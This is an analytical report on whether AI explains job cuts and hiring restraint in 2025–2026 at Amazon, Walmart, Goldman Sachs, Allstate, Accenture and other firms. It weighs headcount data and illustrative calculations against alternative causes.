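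The labor savings in warehouses come mainly from machines that carry, pick and pack, and generative AI has at most a supporting role. Jassy wrote in June 2025 that Amazon was using it to improve stock placement, demand forecasts and the efficiency of its robots.

### Amazon's smaller cuts later in 2026

In her January message, Galetti said Amazon did not plan to announce "broad reductions every few months", though each team would keep making adjustments. By December 2026 this had proved fairly accurate, as Amazon had kept cutting office jobs but in much smaller numbers.

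In July Amazon laid off part of its artificial general intelligence unit, which works on advanced AI. KIRO 7's *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group* (2026) reported that the company had not confirmed how many people were affected. The 121 layoffs in Washington state followed in August. In October the company cut fewer than 1,000 office jobs in the United States, India and Britain, mainly in the division that runs its shopping site, according to Sinkewicz's *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (2026).

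The December round was similar in size. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) reported that it affected fewer than 1,000 employees, and *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) reported about 300 roles cut in the stores team. Glasser, the spokesperson, called it a "relatively small number of roles". Excluding the AI unit, whose losses are unknown, the cuts announced from August to December total at most about 2,100 jobs, or 0.6% of office staff.

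On November 2 Amazon notified Washington state of 95 layoffs. KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) reported that, according to the company, these were part of cuts it had already announced. Adding them to the earlier total could therefore count the same jobs twice. Affected employees had received at least 90 days' notice, and their jobs were to end between December 7 and late January 2027.

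Of all Amazon's cuts, the October 2026 round is the most plausible case of AI directly replacing workers. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* that the round hit customer service, support for independent sellers and retail engineering. More than a year earlier, Jassy had described working AI tools in those areas, including the rebuilt chatbot and software that helps sellers create product pages. By late 2026, AI models could also do far more of an engineer's work than when he wrote.

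But the match is only circumstantial. Amazon described the October cuts as organizational adjustments. Evidence that the chatbot was answering questions those employees used to handle, and that service held up after they left, would help show that AI had taken over the work. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) mentioned Jassy's forecast alongside the December cuts but noted that Amazon had not said AI directly caused them.

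### Walmart's flat headcount

Walmart's September 2025 plan resembles Amazon's warehouse plan more than Amazon's layoffs. Doug McMillon, then chief executive, said that AI would change "literally every job". Donna Morris, the chief people officer, said Walmart would keep about 2.1 million workers worldwide over the next three years, although the mix of jobs would change significantly. The Wall Street Journal reported both remarks, and according to an excerpt on Slashdot, executives expected revenue to keep rising. Walmart confirmed the three-year headcount expectation in a statement to Fortune (2025).

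If headcount is flat, sales per worker grow as fast as total sales. Suppose Walmart sells $700 billion of goods a year, a round number for illustration. With 2.1 million workers, that is about $333,000 each. The table shows the effect of different growth rates over three years. The third column gives the number of extra workers Walmart would need if sales per worker didn't change. The last column assumes that prices rise 3% a year.

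| Annual sales growth | Sales per worker after three years | Extra workers needed at the old rate | Change in sales per worker after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $354,000 | 129,000 | −2.9% |
| 4% | $375,000 | 262,000 | +2.9% |
| 6% | $397,000 | 401,000 | +9.0% |

Inflation accounts for most of the 262,000 hires Walmart would appear to avoid at 4% annual growth, because selling the same goods at higher prices takes no extra work. After inflation, each worker would handle only 2.9% more goods over the three years, or about 1% a year. A retailer could achieve that through better scheduling or more self-checkout, without a major advance in AI.

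Amazon's warehouse target is much more demanding. To sell twice as many products in 2033 as in 2024 with the same US workforce, Amazon would have to increase products sold per worker by about 8% a year for nine years. Because the target is measured in products rather than dollars, inflation wouldn't help Amazon meet it.

Walmart's executives were tracking which kinds of job were growing, shrinking or holding steady within the flat total, so they could decide where to train people. The company was looking to automate some tasks at the back of its stores. It expected to add staff in home delivery and in departments such as bakeries, where employees deal closely with customers, and it had already added truck drivers and maintenance technicians, according to Slashdot's *Walmart CEO Issues Wake-Up Call* (2025). It had also created a job called "agent builder" to make AI tools for the merchants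 who choose what Walmart sells.

According to Axios' *Walmart CEO on AI* (2025), McMillon said in November 2025 that AI would create as many roles as it replaced, provided that workers got the training and tools to use it. Within Walmart, this nearly restates the plan to keep headcount flat, because if the total stays at 2.1 million, jobs added must equal jobs lost, whatever the cause. Most of the new jobs Walmart named don't come from AI. For example, it needs more drivers if customers order more deliveries.

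John Furner, who succeeded McMillon in early 2026, said while still running Walmart's US business that he expected "roughly the same number of people" in two, three or five years, according to Fortune (2026). Walmart's annual filing gave its headcount as about 2.1 million on January 31, 2026, the same as when it announced the plan only four months earlier. Rounding to the nearest 100,000 would hide a change many times larger than its office layoffs.

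### Walmart's merged technology teams

On May 12, 2026, Walmart told staff it was cutting or relocating roughly 1,000 technology and product jobs. Until the previous year, it had run three separate technology operations for its US stores, Sam's Club warehouse stores and international business. Each had its own product teams and AI organization, The Washington Times reported. Walmart then moved all three to one shared platform and found "different teams working on similar problems", according to the memo to staff.

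The reports differ on how many people lost a job. A source told Reuters that Walmart had eliminated 1,000 roles (*Walmart cuts 1,000 roles to simplify operations, source says*, 2026), while other outlets included people whom Walmart had asked to move in their counts. The memo also promised some employees promotions. According to Souza's *Walmart cutting around 1,000 technology jobs*, employees who lost their roles could apply for other openings, and those who qualified would get severance or a relocation allowance.

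Even if all 1,000 left, the effect on Walmart's office staff would be modest. About 92% of Walmart's 1.6 million US employees are paid by the hour. The 1,000 would be less than 1% of the remaining 128,000 or so, who include store managers.

*Walmart Cuts or Relocates 1,000 Tech Jobs as AI Consolidation Accelerates* (JBizNews, 2026) linked the changes to AI, and an Invezz headline (2026) asked whether AI was to blame "again". The memo gave some reason to suspect a link. One of its two signatories was Daniel Danker, executive vice president of AI acceleration, product and design, and it spoke of matching roles to "the work and skills we need going forward".

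But Danker's signature is weak evidence that the cuts were linked to AI. He also leads product management and design, which were among the teams Walmart was merging, so he would have signed even if AI had nothing to do with it. The other signatory, Suresh Kumar, runs Walmart's technology. Newswav reported that a company source told Business Insider the decision was not related to AI automation. According to Souza, Walmart did not attribute any of the cuts to AI when it confirmed them.

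Walmart's record supports the denial better than an unnamed source can. The company had reorganized its offices at the same time of year in 2024 and 2025. In May 2024 it announced that it would lay off or move hundreds of people, bringing staff from Dallas, Atlanta and Toronto to a few main offices, Axios reported. In May 2025 it cut about 1,500 corporate jobs, mainly in technology, e-commerce fulfillment and advertising. Walmart said the 2025 cuts were meant to reduce management layers and complexity, much as Galetti said of Amazon's cuts five months later.

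One of the main offices in the 2024 plan was in Hoboken, New Jersey. Between February 2025 and May 2026, Walmart filed notices that it would cut or move 668 positions there. It was sending most of the latest 100 workers to Arkansas or the San Francisco Bay Area. An employee who moved to Hoboken in 2024 could have faced another move within two years. Walmart seems to keep changing where it wants its office staff to work, and AI doesn't explain that.

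The denial covers only the claim that AI was doing the work of the people who left. Walmart may still have wanted a single platform partly so that it could build each AI tool once instead of three times. In that case AI would have been one reason for the merger, and some of the duplicate jobs may have been in AI teams.

Target also laid off 1,800 corporate employees a few days before Amazon's first round, according to Briefly. Three large retailers therefore reduced office staff within eight months, but the timing alone doesn't justify adding Target's layoffs to the total for cuts where AI was cited.

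## Goldman Sachs, other banks and insurers: slower hiring and redesigned processes

Goldman Sachs gave AI as a reason for its job cuts, although the bank was growing and still working out where to use the technology. Walmart, by contrast, denied that AI had anything to do with its office cuts. On October 14, 2025, Goldman's chief executive David Solomon, president John Waldron and finance chief Denis Coleman sent staff a memo announcing an AI program called OneGS 3.0 and a "limited reduction in roles".

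Goldman planned to make the cuts by the end of the year, eleven weeks later, so the program can't have taken over the work of many people who left in 2025.

### What OneGS 3.0 covers

OneGS 3.0 overhauls an earlier Goldman program called OneGS. Reuters' *Goldman Sachs eyes job cuts and hiring slowdown amid AI push* (2025) lists sales, client onboarding (setting up a new client), lending, regulatory reporting and vendor management among the program's priorities. Regulatory reporting means compiling the figures that bank supervisors require, often from systems that store the same data in different ways. Vendor management covers dealings with suppliers, including contracts and risk checks. In sales, AI could most easily take over preparation, such as gathering what the bank already knows about a client before a meeting.

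All five areas involve a lot of reading, copying and checking. Older software did this work poorly because the documents arrive in so many formats, but language models can read most of them. Operations and compliance staff do much of the work, so the program probably affects them more than the bankers who advise on mergers.

Coleman explained in December 2025 how Goldman would choose what to automate. Estrada (2025), in *Goldman Sachs CFO on the company’s AI reboot, talent, and growth*, reported that the bank had set up six workstreams, each with its own team. Each team reviews the main activities in its area, looks for savings and presents a formal investment case to the bank's leaders, who fund some of the proposals and hold the teams "accountable for the productivity outcomes that follow".

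That accountability probably connects the program to hiring. A team that asks for money has to promise savings, and a saving in headcount is one of the easiest to check. If a team promises that lending can grow 10% without extra staff, its manager will have trouble getting approval for new hires, even if the software arrives late.

Goldman also started counting on savings before these teams had made their cases. The executives wrote in the October memo that the bank's efficiency goals "need to reflect the gains that will come" from AI, Gillespie reported.

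### How faster client onboarding leads to fewer hires

A bank has to establish who new clients are before lending to or trading with them, mainly to avoid handling criminal money or dealing with people under sanctions. This may take minutes for someone opening a savings account, but it can take weeks for a company because the company may have several layers of owners in different countries.

The table shows a typical version of the process for one corporate client. The hours are made up for illustration and don't come from Goldman.

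| Step | What staff do without AI | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in | Request registration papers, ownership charts and tax forms, and chase missing ones | 5 | 4 |
| Reading | Copy names, addresses and ownership shares into the bank's systems | 6 | 1 |
| Checks | Compare the details with company registers, and the names with sanctions lists | 4 | 1 |
| Exceptions | Investigate anything that doesn't match | 3 | 3 |
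| Sign-off | Decide whether to accept the client | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 20 | 11 |

AI saves the most time on reading documents and running checks. Software can pull the directors' names from a scanned certificate and search for them on a sanctions list in seconds. It can't do much to speed up a client who takes two weeks to send a tax form. Bank staff do little work during that delay, so a bank can save many hours of labor while the client waits almost as long as before.

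An exception might be an ownership chart that shows a shareholder owning 24% of the company when the official register shows 42%. Banks commonly have to identify anyone who owns at least 25%, so an analyst needs to find out which figure is right. The software may have misread the chart, the register may be out of date, or the client may be hiding something.

Errors limit how much of the reading a bank can hand over to software. Suppose the software has to extract 20 details from each client's documents and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will get all 20 right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so nearly one file in five would contain a mistake. Unless the software can flag the details it is likely to have got wrong, someone has to check every file, and much of the saving disappears. With 99.9% accuracy on each detail, about 98% of the files would be right.

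Poor data causes the same problem. If two of the bank's systems spell a client's name differently, the software will produce an exception even if it reads both names correctly. This may be why Coleman stressed the accuracy and timeliness of the data behind Goldman's AI projects.

Some screening mistakes are also far more serious than others. An analyst might lose half an hour if the software confuses a client with a sanctioned person of the same name, but the bank could face a large fine if it misses a real match. Banks therefore have good reason to set their screening to raise too many alarms rather than too few, which leaves staff with a lot of false ones to clear. Newer AI agents can do some of that work by comparing birth dates and addresses, so the three hours in the table may be too high. Sign-off is harder to automate because the bank must answer to regulators for the decision and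 will usually want a named person to make it.

To see how this affects hiring, suppose the bank takes on 10,000 corporate clients a year, that number grows by 10% annually, and each employee can spend 1,600 hours a year on onboarding.

- Today: 10,000 × 20 ÷ 1,600 = 125 employees
- In three years without AI: 13,310 × 20 ÷ 1,600 = about 166 employees
- In three years with AI: 13,310 × 11 ÷ 1,600 = about 92 employees

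The bank would need 74 fewer people than it would without AI. Of these, 41 are jobs it would otherwise have added, and 33 are existing positions. If one employee in ten leaves each year and the bank replaces nobody, the team shrinks from 125 to 91 in three years without layoffs.

For this to work, the bank has to stop hiring well before the software is ready. Otherwise it will have more people than it needs in three years and may have to dismiss some of them. Holding back hiring at the start of a program like OneGS 3.0 is therefore sensible but risky, because if the software fails, 91 people will have to do the work of 166.

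Some of the savings may not need AI. Goldman's executives wrote that greater speed meant more than "retooling our platforms" and would involve a review of how the bank organizes people and makes decisions. Coleman also wanted to invest in platforms that the whole bank could share. If three divisions each spend 20 hours checking the same client, a shared file would cut the total from 60 hours to 20. A bank that introduced the shared file and AI together could easily credit AI with the whole saving.

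### Goldman's headcount and its yearly dismissals

Goldman had 48,300 employees at the end of September 2025, 4% more than at the end of 2024. Its forecast that headcount would grow over the full year therefore left room for cuts, because the bank could have lost nearly 1,800 people between October and December and still met the forecast.

Goldman's headcount may also have been at a high point in September, since banks' new graduates usually start work in the summer. Gillespie reported that headcount fell by 700 in the second quarter. If it barely changed in the first quarter, Goldman had about 45,800 employees at the end of June and added roughly 2,500 over the next three months. A fall later in the year could therefore have been partly seasonal.

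Goldman's yearly dismissals for poor performance make the figures harder to interpret. Banking Dive (2025) reported that the bank usually carries them out in September, but in 2025 it moved them up to May and focused particularly on vice presidents, a middle rank at investment banks. In an ordinary year, the dismissals would have come only weeks before the October memo and would have been easy to mistake for part of the AI plan.

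Goldman can hire replacements for the people it dismisses for poor performance in the yearly exercise, whereas the October cuts were meant to remove the jobs themselves. The second-quarter figures suggest that the bank was refilling jobs or creating new ones. If it dismissed its usual 1,400 to 2,300 people and they had all left by the end of June, it must have hired at least 700 others for headcount to fall by only 700.

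Goldman's third-quarter revenue rose 20% from a year earlier to $15.18 billion, and net income rose 37% to $4.1 billion, according to Banking Dive. But expenses also rose, and the bank's shares fell after it published the results on the day of the memo. Ordinary cost pressure could explain a limited cut even without AI.

Revenue also grew much faster than headcount, but that isn't necessarily an early productivity gain from AI. Almost a third of the revenue growth came from investment-banking fees, which rose 42%. Those fees depend heavily on how many companies merge or sell shares, so a busy year for deals can raise revenue per employee whether or not anyone uses AI.

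In the memo, the executives said they were confident they could reinvest the gains from AI in services for clients. In December, Coleman similarly said Goldman didn't want to "simply add more manual processes to drive growth". The bank was still hiring in its main growth areas. This fits the onboarding example, in which a growing bank saves more by not adding jobs than by cutting existing ones.

Slower hiring is especially hard to notice at Goldman because the bank already rejects almost all applicants. Coleman said that more than a million people had asked to move there from other employers and that the bank could hire far less than 1% of them.

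### Other banks

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, was more specific than Goldman. In May 2025, Marianne Lake, who runs its consumer bank, told investors that she expected operations staff there to shrink by about 10% over five years as the bank used more AI and other technology. That is about 2% a year, which the bank could achieve through attrition.

Citigroup's plan was much larger, but it came before banks commonly cited AI when they cut jobs. In January 2024 the bank said it would cut 20,000 jobs by the end of 2026, as chief executive Jane Fraser simplified its structure and removed layers of management. The original reason was closer to Amazon's campaign against bureaucracy, so not all 20,000 cuts can be counted as AI-linked, although Citigroup has since given its staff AI tools.

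Announced job cuts in the United States don't suggest a sharp change at banks in 2026. Of the 30 industries in the Challenger count, nine announced more cuts from January to November 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The nine include insurance and financial technology (fintech), which covers companies such as payment providers. Fintech cuts rose 254% to 15,034. The broader financial category, which includes banks, is not among the nine.

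This is weak evidence about AI in banking, because the count misses jobs a bank never creates. Goldman's hiring restraint wouldn't appear in it, and JPMorgan could reach its 10% target without announcing any layoffs. A lower total also doesn't rule out AI as the reason for some of the cuts banks did announce.

### Insurers' record month

Insurers process many claims much as banks process new clients. An employee receives the documents, compares them with the policy, investigates anything odd and decides whether to pay. Insurers also get many routine phone calls, which AI systems can now answer.

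US insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November 2026, the most on record for the industry in one month. The previous record was 5,459 in November 2008, during the financial crisis. In November 2025, insurers announced 649.

November accounts for 41% of the 13,921 job cuts that insurers announced between January and November 2026. They had already announced 8,210 by the end of October, 54% more than in the first ten months of 2025.

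Actual employment had been falling for longer. Sellers (2026), in *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs*, reported that insurers had shed jobs for 13 months in a row. The decline, whatever its cause, therefore began while insurers were announcing relatively few cuts, a year before the record month.

Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the firm that compiles the count, said insurers and consumer product makers had begun to tie AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". He singled out the insurer Allstate, which mainly sells car and home insurance, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026).

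AI was one factor in Allstate's job cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), which doesn't say how many jobs or which departments were affected. If Challenger counted all of Allstate's cuts in November, they number at most 5,711, the industry's total for that month. Announced cuts in Illinois, where Allstate has its head office, rose to 7,160 that month from 2,058 a year earlier. A large cut at Allstate could explain part of that rise, but so could cuts at other employers in the state.

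AI does not account for all of these cuts. Challenger's firm linked November's health care cuts partly to changes in Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people. Some private insurers sell Medicare plans, so the same changes could have contributed to their cuts.

### What AI was doing at Allstate

Allstate, unlike Goldman at the time of its memo, had already deployed an AI system, ALLIE (Allstate's Large Language Intelligent Ecosystem), on a large scale. In early November 2026, chief executive Tom Wilson said the company had expanded ALLIE to handle millions of service calls, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026).

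As a rough estimate, a phone agent who takes 40 calls a day, 230 days a year, handles 9,200 calls, so three million calls would be a year's work for about 330 agents. The number of jobs affected could be smaller if ALLIE transfers many callers to a person, or if customers call more often because they no longer have to wait. It could be larger if "millions" means ten million. Either way, this is the most plausible case among these financial companies of AI doing work that employees used to do, though evidence that the cuts fell on call-center staff would make it much stronger.

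Allstate also has a customer service agent called Ask Allstate and plans to release a personal assistant for customers in early 2027. Hemenway (2026) reported in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* that the assistant would handle insurance for customers and work with other companies' assistants. Customers who use it won't need to call an Allstate agent or visit the website. Wilson presented it as a way to win more business, but it could also leave less work for sales and service staff.

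Six months before the record month, Wilson argued that companies should use AI to create jobs. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Why Allstate’s Tom Wilson thinks CEOs should create more jobs with AI*, that a company could "just cut costs and move on" but that people wanted good jobs from business. Allstate had asked people on each of its AI teams to look for services that would employ more humans. For example, instead of only paying for a car repair, it could collect the car, have it repaired and return it. Wilson said he might hire 500 extra people "just to try something out".

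Allstate could do this and still cut jobs elsewhere, since a company might hire people to collect damaged cars while needing fewer to answer the phone. Wilson also said shareholders would give a chief executive room to create jobs as long as the company performed well. Allstate's net income fell about 45% in the third quarter because of higher catastrophe losses, according to Hemenway's article. Storm losses vary widely from year to year, so they are a poor reason for a lasting cut in staff, but a bad quarter may have made new hiring harder to justify.

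Wilson had linked technology to job losses long before ALLIE. Fortune (2018) reported that he predicted AI would "rip through this economy like a tsunami" and said Allstate had already cut 550 auto adjusters because technology had made their jobs unnecessary. Adjusters assess damage to cars and estimate repair costs, and photographs can replace many of their visits. Wilson gave the number of jobs, the occupation and the cause, which is more informative than saying AI was "a factor".

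Two years later Allstate announced a restructuring that would affect about 3,800 employees, mainly in claims, sales, service and support. It aimed to lower costs as part of a plan to win market share, according to CollisionWeek's *Allstate Announces 3,800 Staff Reduction as Part of Restructuring Plan* (2020). Allstate was already cutting costs in some of the areas where ALLIE now works, so it would probably have kept looking for savings there even without generative AI.

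## Accenture and other consultancies: replacing staff who lack the skills wanted

Accenture said it was dismissing people it couldn't retrain in the skills its clients wanted, and hiring others who had them. That explanation did not depend on software taking over anyone's work. A fall of 12,000 in its headcount, which made news in September 2025, left it with about 779,000 employees. A year later it had about 814,000.

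### How a company can dismiss people and still grow

Chief executive Julie Sweet called retraining Accenture's "primary strategy". More than 550,000 employees, or 71% of the total, had learned the basics of generative AI. The company also had 77,000 specialists in AI and data, up from 40,000 in fiscal 2023 (its fiscal years end on August 31).

Suppose a smaller consultancy has 1,000 people who maintain old software and 200 who build data systems. Clients' needs change, and the firm now has work for only 700 people in maintenance but 550 in data. It retrains 200 of the maintenance staff, dismisses 100 and hires 150 data engineers. Its headcount rises from 1,200 to 1,250 even though it has laid off 100 people, and AI hasn't done any of their jobs.

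Accenture dismissed people "on a compressed timeline", as Sweet put it, rather than relying on attrition, probably for two reasons. People with sought-after skills find new jobs most easily, so those who resigned might be the ones the firm wanted to keep. Consultants without a project also draw a salary while earning the firm no fees.

Accenture didn't explain how it decided which staff could not be retrained. HR Leader's *Accenture culling staff it can’t train to use AI, 12,000 already axed* (2025) assumed that the test was whether staff could use AI, as did the headline of Lichtenberg's *Accenture’s $865 million reinvention includes saying goodbye to people* (2025). Sweet spoke more broadly of "the skills we need", which could include knowledge of a particular software system. Completing the basic AI course can't have been the test, because about 229,000 employees had not yet taken it and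 Accenture dismissed far fewer.

Sweet made fluency in AI a condition of promotion at Accenture, according to *Accenture’s Julie Sweet blew up 50 years of company history* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The skills argument also relied partly on a forecast. Accenture earned $2.7 billion from generative AI and related projects in fiscal 2025, three times as much as the year before but less than 4% of its revenue. That figure excludes the data work that often comes with such projects and any AI that Accenture's staff used on other jobs.

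### The fall in headcount is not a count of dismissals

InsiderPH's *Accenture job cuts hit 22,000 in 2025* (2025) reports that Accenture's headcount fell by 11,419 between May and August 2025. It adds this to a fall of 10,407 in the previous quarter and calls the total job cuts. But both figures are net changes, and resignations at Accenture are much larger than either.

Accenture's staff were resigning at an annual rate of 16% in the quarter to May 2025, according to the company's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with the US securities regulator a year later. In a workforce of about 796,000, that is about 32,000 resignations in three months. Since headcount fell by only 10,407, Accenture must have hired at least 21,000 people in the same quarter. It could have reduced headcount by that much just by hiring less, without dismissing anyone.

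That quarter also came before the restructuring program, which began between June and August. So nearly half of the 22,000 "job cuts" were not part of the program Sweet described in September.

### What the $865 million paid for

Accenture recorded a charge of $615 million for the program in the quarter to August 2025 and expected about $250 million more in the next one. The charge also covered losses on two acquired businesses that it was selling, whose value it lowered in its accounts ("impairment of assets" in Accenture (2025)). Dividing the total of $865 million by 12,000 departures, which gives about $72,000 each, therefore overstates the cost per departure.

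The program ended in November 2025. Accenture's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to February gives the final cost and breaks it down for the first time.

| Part of the charge | Forecast in September 2025 | Final |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2025 | $615 million | $615 million |
| September to November 2025 | About $250 million | $308 million |
| Total | About $865 million | $923 million |
| Severance within the total | Not given | $628 million |
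| Mainly the sale of two businesses | Not given | $295 million |

Nearly a third of the money therefore had little to do with dismissals. The $628 million of severance covers six months of dismissals, while the 12,000 is a net change in headcount over three months, so dividing one by the other, which gives about $52,000, doesn't show the average severance per person.

Accenture's $628 million severance bill allows a rough estimate of how many people it dismissed. Its payroll in the six months to February 2026 was equivalent to about $62,000 a year per employee. If dismissed employees received half a year's pay on average, the bill would cover about 20,000 people, or about 10,000 if they received a full year's pay. The number would be lower if most of them worked in high-wage countries.

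Accenture's charge in the program's second quarter was mostly severance. Europe, the Middle East and Africa accounted for 55% of it, but for only 37% of the company's revenue over that half-year. Dismissals tend to cost more in much of Europe, and employers often have to consult staff representatives first, which may be why these costs came late and exceeded the forecast.

Chief financial officer Angie Park expected savings of more than $1 billion. If she meant a yearly saving, it would equal the pay of about 16,000 average employees, which is within the range above.

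### Weak demand as a rival explanation

Accenture might simply have had too many people for the work available. Its revenue grew 7% in fiscal 2025 after adjusting for exchange rates, but only 4.5% in the final quarter, and it forecast growth of 2% to 5% for fiscal 2026. Part of the slowdown came from the US government delaying and canceling contracts. Federal work made up 8% of revenue in 2024, according to The Star's *Accenture beats revenue estimates, plans $865 million restructuring amid AI shift* (2025). Accenture expected federal work to shrink by around 15% in the following quarter, which would take about 1.2% off total revenue.

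Accenture had also made large cuts before it talked about AI skills. In March 2023 it announced 19,000 job cuts over 18 months to lower its costs. It recorded the expense under "business optimization", a heading that still had $438 million of costs in fiscal 2024.

Other figures fit the skills explanation better. Accenture's utilization, roughly the share of its consultants' working time spent on client projects, was 93% in the quarter when the program began, up from 92% the quarter before. If demand had collapsed, more consultants would have been idle. This evidence has a weakness, though, because dismissing idle consultants also raises utilization.

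Accenture's payroll figures don't suggest that it was also using the program to replace expensive staff with cheaper ones. Payroll cost per employee was nearly 10% higher in the quarter to February 2026 than a year earlier, or about 5% higher after a rough adjustment for exchange rates. Ordinary pay rises could account for much of the increase, but a large move to cheaper staff should have pushed the figure down.

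The best evidence that a shortage of work was not the only reason for Accenture's staff cuts comes from the spring of 2026, when demand was weak in places. In the quarter to May, consulting revenue rose only 1% after adjusting for exchange rates. New bookings, the value of contracts signed, fell 16% in managed services, where Accenture runs a client's computer systems or office processes for several years. Investors focused on those bookings and on a narrower growth forecast, according to *Accenture postQ* (Jain and Khandelwal, 2026). Yet Accenture added about 13,000 people that quarter, soon after the cuts.

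Slower growth may still have affected the timing. When revenue is growing quickly, a consultancy can find work for nearly everyone and has less reason to decide who can't be retrained. Accenture also sells AI projects, so a story about getting its own staff ready for AI helps its marketing.

### Headcount rose, as Accenture had forecast

Park had declined to say how much headcount would grow in fiscal 2026. The table lists headcount over time from Accenture's reports, with the August 2026 figure from its *Fact Sheet*.

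| Date | Employees | Change since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | 801,000 | |
| May 31, 2025 | 791,000 | −10,000 |
| August 31, 2025 | 779,000 | −12,000 |
| February 28, 2026 | 786,000 | +7,000 |
| May 31, 2026 | 799,000 | +13,000 |
| August 31, 2026 | 814,000 | +15,000 |

Accenture gained about 35,000 employees in fiscal 2026, an increase of 4.5%. That gain was three times the size of the drop in headcount that made headlines, and it left the company with 13,000 more employees than in February 2025.

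Some of the 35,000 joined Accenture when it bought their companies. It spent $1.86 billion on acquisitions in the six months to February 2026. Its purchase of the security firm CyberCX, agreed in the summer of 2025, was to bring about 1,400 specialists. Accenture expected acquisitions to add about 1.5% to revenue in fiscal 2026. If they added the same share to its workforce, they would account for about 12,000 of the new employees, leaving about 23,000 from ordinary hiring.

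It is less clear that the newcomers had the AI skills that others lost their jobs for lacking. Accenture was aiming for 80,000 AI and data specialists by the end of fiscal 2026, only 3,000 more than it already had. Unless it far exceeded that target, most of its headcount growth came from people in other kinds of work. Some were graduates. According to Fortune, an Accenture executive said in May 2026 that the company was hiring more entry-level staff out of college than the year before.

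Sweet presented the annual results on October 1, 2026. She said that AI productivity gains had raised revenue per employee, and that Accenture would keep hiring in 2027, including at entry level, but more slowly (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*).

Revenue grew 5% after adjusting for exchange rates, but the rise in revenue per employee depends on how employees are counted. It was only about 0.5% based on headcount at the end of each year, and nearly 4% based on the average of the February, May and August figures. The average is the better measure because people who joined in August had little time to earn fees. Even so, higher prices or a shift toward better-paid projects could produce the same gain without AI.

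Hiring restraint in 2027 would therefore be the first sign in Accenture's headcount of AI reducing its need for labor.

### When clients pay for hours

AI also threatens the way consultancies make money, because they bill many of their contracts by time. If a project takes 10,000 hours at $150 an hour, the client pays $1.5 million. If AI cuts the hours by 30%, the client pays $1.05 million, and the consultancy has to sell 43% more projects to bill as many hours as before.

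Under a fixed-price contract, the consultancy still receives $1.5 million but pays for fewer hours of work. It keeps the saving until the contract comes up for renewal and a rival using the same tools offers to do the work for less.

In September 2025, a JPMorgan analyst asked Sweet whether AI would lower prices and revenue in this way. She said it would do the opposite. Clients have a nearly endless list of technology projects, she said, so when Accenture saves them money on one, they spend it on the next. Accenture's revenue growth in fiscal 2026, at the top of its forecast range, is consistent with her answer.

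Managed services, which bring in about half of Accenture's revenue, look more exposed because they include routine work such as processing payments and maintaining software. At Ecolab, a water and hygiene company, Accenture installed AI agents that match customers' payments to invoices. People used to do all of this matching, and the agents now do about 60% of it. Ecolab paid Accenture to build the system, but a client that had outsourced the matching would then need to buy fewer hours of work.

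The 16% fall in managed services bookings could be an early sign of this, but Accenture warns that bookings swing from quarter to quarter with the timing of a few very large contracts. Managed services revenue was still growing 5%, faster than consulting. By October, Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026) described AI services as a way to offset pressure on revenue, with faster growth expected only from fiscal 2029.

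Clients could also use AI to do the work themselves. Sweet said in 2025 that many had tried, produced a promising test version and then come to Accenture because they couldn't extend it to the whole company. AI models have become much more capable since then, but she thought the main obstacle was reorganizing the client's processes and getting people to change how they work, which a better model doesn't necessarily solve.

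### The pyramid of junior staff

A traditional consultancy employs many junior staff, fewer managers and a handful of partners, who own the firm and bring in clients. It charges clients much more for an hour of a junior's time than it pays the junior. The table uses an invented team to show where the money comes from.

| Level | People | Fee per hour | Hours billed per person | Fees per year | Pay per year | Surplus |
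|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 1 | $600 | 800 | $0.48 million | Share of profit | $0.48 million |
| Managers | 3 | $350 | 1,600 | $1.68 million | $0.75 million | $0.93 million |
| Juniors | 12 | $200 | 1,600 | $3.84 million | $1.44 million | $2.40 million |
| Total | 16 | | | $6.00 million | $2.19 million | $3.81 million |

Juniors bring in 63% of the surplus, though their hourly fee is the lowest. They also do much of the work that language models are good at, such as finding information, building spreadsheets and drafting slides. If AI halved the junior hours the team needed, the firm could manage with six juniors instead of twelve, but the surplus would fall by $1.2 million, or 31%. To make up the loss, the partner would have to charge more per hour or win more projects.

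Managers usually start as juniors, so a firm that halves its graduate intake will also have fewer people to promote several years later. It can hire managers from rivals, but not if they have all made the same cut. This may be one reason Accenture kept hiring graduates. Unlike the firm in the table, Accenture is a listed company, with shareholders instead of partners, and much of its staff runs technology for clients rather than advising them.

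### PwC, McKinsey and Capgemini

PwC, an auditing, tax and consulting firm, has reduced graduate hiring more openly. In 2025 Business Insider reported on an internal presentation that showed plans to cut annual hiring of entry-level associates in the United States by 32%, from 3,242 to 2,197, by fiscal 2028. PwC linked the cut to AI. Its worldwide headcount fell by about 5,600, or 1.5%, to 364,000 in the year to June 2025.

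PwC had also promised in 2021 to add 100,000 jobs over five years. Its global chair, Mohamed Kande, told the BBC in November 2025 that the world had looked very different then, and that with AI the firm would want a different set of people. He said PwC was looking for hundreds of AI engineers and struggling to find them. Accenture makes a similar argument about skills, but PwC planned to adjust largely by hiring fewer graduates. PwC's plan runs to 2028, so it depends on a forecast of what AI will do, and the firm can change it each year.

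McKinsey's headcount fell 11%, from about 45,000 at the end of 2023 to about 40,000 in mid-2025. AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because the decline followed a decade of rapid hiring and much of it happened when AI tools were far weaker than they are now. The firm's later plans have more to do with AI. In January 2026 its managing partner, Bob Sternfels, said McKinsey was increasing its client-facing staff by about 25% and shrinking the rest by a similar proportion, and that the smaller support teams were producing 10% more.

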